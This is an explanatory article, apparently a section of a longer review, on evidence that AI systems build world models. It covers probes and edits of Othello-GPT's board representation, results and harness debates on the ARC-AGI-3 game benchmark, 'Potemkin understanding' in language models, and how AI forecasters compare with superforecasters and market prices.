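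Even a score of 99.6 per cent should be compared with a floor, because some of the board is obvious from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends this for every probe score and defines the floor as what simple inputs already predict. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, measured the share of errors each probe avoided compared with always guessing each square's most common state. A linear probe on the raw list of moves avoided 79.2 per cent, which serves as a rough floor, and one on the trained network's activity avoided 97.5 per cent. The moves determine the board completely, so the maximum is 100 per cent. Using the network's activity therefore closed (97.5 − 79.2)/(100 − 79.2), or 88 per cent, of the gap left by the probe on the moves.

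### Changing the board

Even an accurate probe may be reading information that the network never uses. Brodjian and colleagues produced an extreme case by removing the flips from Othello but keeping the rule for placing discs. Every game then fills in the same checkerboard, with each square always the same colour. A linear probe read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network with random weights.

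Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the information. Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game and adjusted its activity until the probe read a different colour on one square. They then let the network finish its prediction. The edit should have made it predict legal moves for the altered board if it worked from the board, but not if it chose moves by continuing familiar sequences.

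For an altered board with *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Each illegal move included also leaves out a legal one, so 0.12 errors is about one misplaced move in every 17 boards. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 with a simpler edit, which added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activity in every layer.

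Both groups edited several layers, which raises the worry that they were forcing an answer on the network. Li and colleagues explained that later layers also draw on unedited activity and partly restore the original board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's running activity to scratch paper on which successive layers build up the board and use it at the same time. Brodjian and colleagues have since found that a single edit works after the fourth or fifth layer but fails after the sixth, apparently because the network has by then begun computing legal moves from the board.

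Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on both standard Othello and a version in which a move deletes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. Directions found with standard Othello changed a network's predictions for the other version nearly as well as directions found with that version. The network had apparently learned one way of representing a board and used it for both sets of rules.

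Editing the model's representation of the board can fail even when a probe reads it accurately. In another variant by Brodjian and colleagues, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and discs never flip. The legal moves still depend on who owns each disc, and a linear probe avoided 98.8 per cent of the errors. The researchers scored edits from −1, where predictions match the original board, to +1, where they match the edited one. Two probe-based methods scored +0.82 and +0.83 on standard Othello but −0.23 and −0.96 on this variant.

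This failure doesn't prove that the network ignored the board. A different method, which learned to write a whole internal state for a given board, scored +0.86 when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence that a network uses the board than a failed edit is that it doesn't. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that complicated rules make a network more likely to track the full board because fewer simple shortcuts predict equally well.

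### Many local rules

The network could compute the board it uses in more than one way. A programmer would start with the opening position and update it after each move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues traced a circuit that works differently, in which a single neuron responds to a trapping move and shifts the network's representation of the affected discs towards the other colour. Vafa and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' work as evidence that the network relies on "bags of heuristics" and has no coherent world model.

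One such rule might be that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, both of those discs count as belonging to the player who just moved. The rule is often right, but it fails when that player has no disc at the far end of the line, and other rules then have to correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that many neurons follow compact logical rules and that intervening on these neurons changes the model's predictions in the expected way. It also reports more distributed computation that doesn't reduce to such rules.

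Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a rough check of a square's surroundings may be enough to predict whether it is legal. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcuts and the board.

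The local rules are good evidence that the model doesn't use a single compact algorithm, but weak evidence that it lacks an internal board. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer with eight layers can't update a board one move at a time through a game of 60 moves. It has to work out the effects of many moves in parallel, and it could plausibly do so with a large collection of partial rules. If later layers use the resulting board to choose moves, the model still has an internal board.

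Othello-GPT may be less reliable than a short program with the rules of Othello, which would give illegal moves no probability. The 0.01 per cent error rate counts only the model's top choice. Cao and colleagues instead added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1 per cent by move 58.

### Enough of the board for the next move

Vafa and colleagues raised a different objection in the same paper as the orbit experiment. They suggested that a network may learn only as much of the board as it needs to find the legal next moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, as in these two versions of a single row, described from the point of view of the player about to move:

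| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | empty | theirs | mine | mine | mine | empty |
| Row B | empty | theirs | mine | theirs | mine | empty |

If we ignore the rest of the board, the only legal move in either row is square 1, which traps the disc on square 2. A network that grouped boards by their legal next moves would treat the rows as the same. But after the player takes square 1, the opponent has no legal move in row A, while in row B the opponent can play square 6, trapping the disc on square 5.

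The researchers tested for this grouping with their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes copies of a network on random labels for boards and compares the copies' answers. Their transformer, whose top move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, scored 0.703 out of 1 on the probe for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. The score for telling different boards apart was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal next moves and 0.625 when the legal moves differed.

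In another test, they fine-tuned Mamba networks, which have a different design, to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true board.

An untrained transformer did no worse on the inductive bias probe, with scores of 0.708 and 0.843. Another of the paper's results shows that learning Othello did help with a new task about the board, though the probe scores alone would suggest otherwise. After fine-tuning to judge whether black or white had more discs, the transformer that had learned Othello was 95.6 per cent accurate, while one that started from random weights reached 75.4 per cent.

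The probe's Othello test was also narrow. It used 210 ten-move openings made up of the same moves in different orders, and each copy was trained on only 100 labelled examples. With 500 examples, the trained transformer's score for telling boards apart rose to 0.853, but its score for treating identical boards alike fell to 0.578. The finding that the model groups boards by legal moves is better supported than any general conclusion from the two headline scores.

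*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why the grouping is only partial. It compares squares that affect the legal next moves with squares that don't, such as square 4 in the example. Probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately, especially in deeper layers, but still better than chance.

The researchers traced this to the training signal. Predicting the next move does not detectably train the network to represent squares irrelevant to that move. But the network's later predictions use its activity from earlier moves, so errors on later moves also train it to record squares that will matter then. The same weights also process every position in the game, so a method learned where a square matters carries over to positions where it doesn't. Training only on next-move prediction can therefore produce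 a fairly complete representation of the board, though it is less accurate for squares that don't affect the next move.

### Which claims still stand

Li and colleagues' central claim, that a transformer trained only on lists of random legal moves can represent the board and use that representation to choose moves, has held up. Nanda and colleagues contradicted their further claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear by reading and editing it linearly.

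Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. With the full synthetic training set, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The models' internal features resembled one another closely. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board. This overstates the evidence, because models could resemble one another by learning the same shortcuts. Error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

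The claim does not extend to every network that predicts Othello moves. Li and colleagues also trained one on championship games, and its top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues describe another test of a network trained on championship games, from Vafa's earlier study that included the Manhattan taxi rides. This network could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The network trained on synthetic games did not have this problem. Those games were played at random and cover many positions that experts avoid, which probably makes shortcuts less useful. But the synthetic set was also more than a hundred times larger, so the amount of data could also explain the difference.

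*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. On Beckmann and Queloz's graded account, Othello-GPT is a good example of state-of-the-world understanding, because it updates its record of the board as the game changes. The evidence for principled understanding is weaker, since researchers have found many local rules but no compact rule.

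The network meets some of the standards used to judge whether a person understands something. It can answer what-if questions, since it gives correct moves on impossible boards, although researchers had to pose these questions by editing its activity. Fine-tuning also lets such a network apply what it has learned to a new problem, such as counting discs. But it cannot explain a move, and its training games were random, so they contained no sign that players try to win.

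## Frontier models in unfamiliar games

Othello-GPT learned a single game, and the orbit model learned a single kind of motion. Frontier models, the strongest general systems, are trained on text about many games and physical laws. They can also write a hypothesis in words or code and try an action to see what it does. They may not share the small networks' weaknesses, so they need to be tested separately.

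ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to test whether AI systems can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them.

### What the player sees

Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game, and nothing changes between moves. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), nobody tells the player what the objects represent, how the inputs affect them or what completes a level.

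In the game s5i5, the grid contains coloured mechanisms that can grow, shrink and turn. On one level, clicking the cell at (39, 4) shortens the mechanism of colour 9, clicking (59, 11) lengthens the one of colour 14, and clicking (49, 18) rotates part of the arrangement. The player has to discover these effects by clicking, and work out which arrangement counts as a win.

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers tried to rule out shortcuts. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that a player needs only basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and agents. Apart from the easy opening levels, they rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Official scores come from 55 private games, which the designers made different in kind from the 25 public ones, so the benchmark is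 an out-of-distribution test, at least relative to the public games.

### How scoring works

A model earns points for each level it completes, and more points for using fewer actions:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level the first time they saw the game. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent for the level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human figure, so the slowest possible completion earns 4 per cent. A model that takes fewer actions than the human figure earns extra credit, up to a cap.

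Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. A model that completes the first four levels at the human pace and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67 per cent. If it needs twice as many actions on each of those four levels, it scores 17 per cent.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

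### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. A model that completed only the first level of a five-level game at human pace would have earned 6.7 per cent, so the models were failing or barely completing even the easiest levels. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up (%) | Set-up adapted to the developer's models (%) |
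|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the foundation's December results. The 97.7 per cent for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't label the set-ups. The table's figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapted score, so the Fable figure is very probably an adapted score too.

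### Help or the removal of an obstacle

The set-up, which ARC Prize calls a harness, is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. It matters because the model's only record of earlier requests is what the software sends back to it.

In July, OpenAI found that the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The set-up also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. OpenAI's alternative kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

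Neither change gives the model any information about a game. The people ARC Prize tested could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapted set-up looks much more like removing an obstacle than giving outside help. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights one of the September results. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted set-up, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard one. The model should have had little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so the handling of the game record may account for much of the gain.

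ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply to OpenAI that a single set-up without special settings keeps comparisons between developers fair. The standard set-up also leaves the model to decide what to write down for later, which ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to do. But a score of 70.3 per cent depends on both this skill and the ability to work out rules, so the adapted score is the better measure of whether a model can infer rules at all.

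Some other set-ups do give models help. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The model still has to find the rules, but people supplied the method. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99 per cent on the public games this way, with no change to their weights. Where Opus 4.8 scored poorly, the researchers reran the game with Fable 5 and kept the better score.

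Help of this kind doesn't always transfer. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* describes a set-up from Duke University that lets a model search its own history with code, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The first result also shows that the model could read the grids well enough to play. This matters because low scores could otherwise reflect poor spatial perception. To address that concern, *DiG-bench* (2026) recreates the logic of five of the games in short strings of text.

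### Evidence that models infer the rules

A system can make some progress in these games without understanding them. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried a great many of them. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent.

On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind search could not produce such short solutions to levels that random play almost never wins. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has the mechanics right, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

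Astra also wrote its rules down. Its notes on s5i5 recorded the length of each mechanism, the location of each control and plans such as extending one mechanism to 3, retracting another to 2 and then shortening the first to 1. When researchers let it run code, it built tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, handle the patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

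These notes and programs are world models in a fairly strong sense, since they cover both a game's state and its rules, and Astra revised them as the game grew more complicated. The small orbit model, by contrast, made force predictions that followed no compact law. One reason for the difference may be that the orbit model only received recorded positions, while a player can run experiments to separate cause from coincidence, such as clicking a control and watching which mechanism moves.

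A weaker model can also benefit from keeping explicit hypotheses. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system on an open model. The system tests guesses with short batches of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Frieder did not train it on the test games, though one of the selected entries used weights with extra training for this kind of task.

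How Astra arrives at its rules is much less clear. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing advocate of symbolic world models, welcomes the evidence that Astra builds them. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Astra's notes are also weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board. The notes show that Astra can state a rule, and its good moves suggest that it uses the rule. To test this, an experimenter would have to change a line in the notes and see whether the moves changed to match.

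Training is another uncertainty. Because the games are private, a model can't have memorised their solutions, but a developer could train it on millions of artificial games in a similar style. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A model with that kind of practice would still have to find the rules of each new game, but its skill might not extend far beyond grid games. The games also have deterministic rules and a definite goal for each level, which is rarely true of problems outside them.

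### Correct definitions, wrong applications

An earlier study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), found models failing in the opposite way, when they already had the rule. The paper starts from the reason exams work for people, which is that human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one, so a correct definition is good evidence that the person can use the concept. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if only a person with the right concept could answer them correctly.

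Write *f*(*x*) = 1 if someone accepts *x* as a valid use of a concept and 0 if not, and write *f*\* for the correct judgements. A keystone *S* is a smallest set of examples for which, among all the ways people interpret the concept,

*f* = *f*\* on *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere

This need not hold for a model, which may misunderstand in ways no person would. A model has Potemkin understanding when it gets every example in *S* right but gets others wrong.

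The researchers tested seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. It then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, produce examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

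The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time at both producing and editing examples. They judged examples wrongly in about 28 per cent of cases, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate at producing examples, 23 per cent, and Qwen2-VL had the highest, 62 per cent.

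Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 (perfect consistency) to 1 (chance), so it often rejected its own examples. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.04, yet it misapplied concepts about as often as the others. Its errors look more like a stable misunderstanding than the incoherence the researchers emphasise.

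The comparison with people is the weak part of the study. To show that the tasks were not simply too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make mistakes on these tasks. Some of the labels also required judgement, such as whether a post in an online forum shows a particular bias. The reported rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, long before GPT-6 Astra, and can't be used as estimates for current models.

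The argument about exams still applies to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize also calibrated its games on people. A model might, in principle, win by relying on something other than the rules a person would have to find. This is less likely than a model defining a haiku without understanding it, because training text contains many definitions to repeat. A private game has no published solution, and winning takes many correct moves over several levels that combine the mechanics in new ways. A wrong idea about a control in s5i5 would soon produce a wrong move. A stricter test would swap two of the controls after a win and count how many moves the model needs to correct its notes.

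## AI forecasts of world events

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger wrote in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that one reason to test models on upcoming real-world events is that the outcomes can't be in any training text. A model can't remember the result of a future election, as it might with a past one, but a correct forecast may still come from luck, a long-run average or someone else's forecast.

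Questions about past events give quicker results, but the answers tend to leak into the search results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The researchers tested it mainly on past questions and limited its searches to articles from before a set date. If the question is whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December 2024, even a search for "Google stock price analysis" can return a page that states the outcome, because publishers update old pages. The researchers estimated that about 1.65 per cent of search results contained a leak, so they also ran the system on questions that were still open.

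### The Brier score

Forecasters give probabilities, so a single outcome rarely proves them right or wrong. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, implies a 0.70 chance of that event. One model copies this forecast, and another forecasts 0.80. If the event occurs, the first model's squared error is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second's is 0.04. If it doesn't occur, the errors are 0.49 and 0.64. Over many such questions, the second model has a lower average error only if the events occur more than 75 per cent of the time.

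A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. But a good score, like a low penalty in next-token training, doesn't show how the forecaster chose its probability. Even one that copies other people's forecasts can score well without knowing anything about the event.

### How a forecasting system works

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so developers build software around the model to gather later news. In the system that Alur and colleagues describe, ten agents, each a separate run of a language model, research the same question. Each agent chooses its own searches, follows up on what it finds, and gives a probability with its reasons. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the agents, such as two different figures for how often similar events have happened, and runs more searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's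 revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten agents' forecasts.

The last step corrects for the models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 0.5. It multiplies the log-odds of the forecast, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81.

Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors. If one agent forecasts 0.6 and another 1.0 for an event that occurs, their scores are 0.16 and 0, or 0.08 on average. Their average forecast, 0.8, scores 0.04. On 498 questions, a single agent scored 0.118 and the average of ten scored 0.114. Adding the supervisor lowered the score to 0.1125, and correcting for hedging lowered it to 0.108.

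Search improved the forecasts even more. In August 2025, the researchers ran the system on open prediction markets without letting it see the prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search (lower is better). Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than always giving a probability of 0.5. The market price scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system was better than the market.

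People supply much of the method that AI forecasters use. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs its own bots with a fixed prompt that instructs the model to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This advice is sensible because 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in the site's spring 2026 tournament resolved to No.

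Such advice works badly when change speeds up. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. AI did solve one, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One such miss could be bad luck, but underestimating progress every year looks more like the mistake Kepler's astronomer makes when the sun's mass changes.

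### Parity with superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main benchmark for comparing AI systems with expert human forecasters. The benchmark poses 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of riots. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One market question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

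In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions (lower scores are better). They projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review the reasoning before it gives a final answer.

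The evidence that these AI systems match superforecasters is a set of p-values: 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because a test with too few questions could give high p-values even if the accuracies differed.

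The institute's main caveat is that the human forecasts date from 2024. Newer AI systems answered different questions, so comparing them with the human forecasters depends on estimates of how hard each set of questions was. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The company also complains that some market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI, but its objection about teamwork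 is sound. ForecastBench compares the superforecasters with AI systems that pool many forecasts and search for information until the deadline. The superforecasters did neither as fully as they could, although the benchmark does take the median of their forecasts.

The company's third objection is that systems may copy the market. ForecastBench includes the market price in the prompt for its main leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues had already found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best model of 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. GPT-4.5 repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point, so it added almost nothing to the market price on these questions.

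GPT-4.5 had no access to news, so it had little basis for a forecast that differed from the price. Systems that can search have more information, but they can also look up newer prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but no better. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

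### The copier line

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works out what a system would score on ForecastBench by repeating the price in its prompt. For market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. It then converts the average difference, *A*, into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*))

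Here *C* is the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The benchmark uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, but the price in the prompt is ten days older, and its average Brier score is 0.0076 higher. A system that repeats the price in the prompt therefore has an *A* of 0.0076 and an index of 70.93. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

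Most entries scored lower than they would have by copying the market price. The institute runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. With it, their median was 68.1, still lower than the score for repeating the price unchanged.

Dominus then tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because some entries will beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with average errors 0.0220 and 0.0173 below the market's (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017 before correction).

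Dominus considers the uncorrected p-values fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for already leading on market questions, and the later test presumably included some of the same results.

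The 442 entries were tested against the price on the due date, which wasn't in the prompt, although Dominus describes them as worse than the price they were shown. An entry that copied the supplied price exactly would fall slightly short on this test, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they were given. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above 70.93, but the analysis doesn't show how many of them were just lucky.

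Even so, the market is a demanding standard. About half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If the price is 0.97 and the event occurs, a forecaster that copies the price scores 0.0009, which leaves almost no room for improvement. But prediction requires adding information to what the forecaster was given, and most of these entries were not shown to do this on market questions.

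### Forecasts that improve on the market price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. To test for this, Alur and colleagues took a weighted average of their system's forecasts and market prices, and estimated the weights from the data. If the system's forecasts were only the market price plus some noise, their weight would be about zero.

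The test used 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology. The researchers withheld the prices and blocked the largest prediction-market sites.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0.126 |
| Market price alone | 0.111 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.106 |

The best weights for combining the two forecasts were about 0.67 for the market and 0.33 for the system, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the system's weight. If the market's forecast is 0.70 and the system's is 0.80, the combined forecast is about 0.73.

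The system was less accurate than the market, as most ForecastBench entries were, but its errors differed enough from the market's that combining the two forecasts cancelled some of them. This is the best evidence that an AI system has added information to a market forecast, and it doesn't conflict with the copier line.

The improvement of about 0.005 on the market questions is small, and the test used past events, so leaked answers could account for part of it. The researchers estimated that leaks could have changed their results by less than 1 per cent, but they checked this on ForecastBench questions, not the market questions. The 1,610 questions also include five forecasts for each market, so they provide much less evidence than 1,610 separate events would.

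### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. Bots could answer only in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots on a separate set of questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. For an event that occurs,

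score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

When the bots assign an event a probability of 0.80 and the professionals assign it 0.70, the bots gain 13.4 points if the event occurs. If it doesn't occur, the formula uses the probabilities of No, 0.20 and 0.30, and the bots lose 40.5 points.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the bots' average score per question in every season with professionals:

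| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer, the professionals led by 0.26 points, about the difference between forecasts of 0.700 and 0.702 for an event that occurs. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 93 per cent of such contests (p = 0.935). A real difference of a few points in either direction is still possible. In spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.9 to 2.4 points.

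These results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's because the AI systems and the people answered the same new questions, and the people worked together. They also supersede the statement in Good Judgment's July article that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin".

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to a team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes was leading the separate Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually, on 20 August 2026. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

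### Conditional and causal forecasts

An accurate forecast of a single event is weak evidence that the forecaster understands its causes, because anything correlated with the event helps predict it. Alexander contrasts ordinary questions, such as "Will the Democrats win the next election?", with conditional ones, such as "If they win, how likely is a stock market crash?" The answer to a conditional question depends on how the two events are related, so a forecaster can't get it from the status quo alone, and there is seldom a market price to copy.

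That relation need not be causal. Suppose voters tend to turn to the opposition when the economy is weak, and that the winner has no effect on the economy at all:

| Economy at the election | How often this happens | Chance the opposition wins | Chance of a slump next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

A slump follows 47 per cent of the opposition's victories and only 30 per cent of its defeats. A forecaster who gives those two numbers has answered the conditional question correctly. But it would be wrong to conclude that the opposition causes slumps, because changing only the winner would leave the chance of a slump at 40 per cent. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(*Y* | *X*) and the probability after forcing *X* to happen as P(*Y* | do(*X*)). How an orbit would change if the sun lost half its mass is a question of the second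 kind.

Alexander reports a suggestion that AI systems could build causal forecasts from many conditional ones. In the example, when the forecaster also conditions on the economy, the forecast is 60 per cent if the economy is weak and 20 per cent if it is strong, whoever wins, so the winner's apparent effect disappears. This works only if the forecaster thinks to include the economy, and deciding which variables matter already takes some causal understanding.

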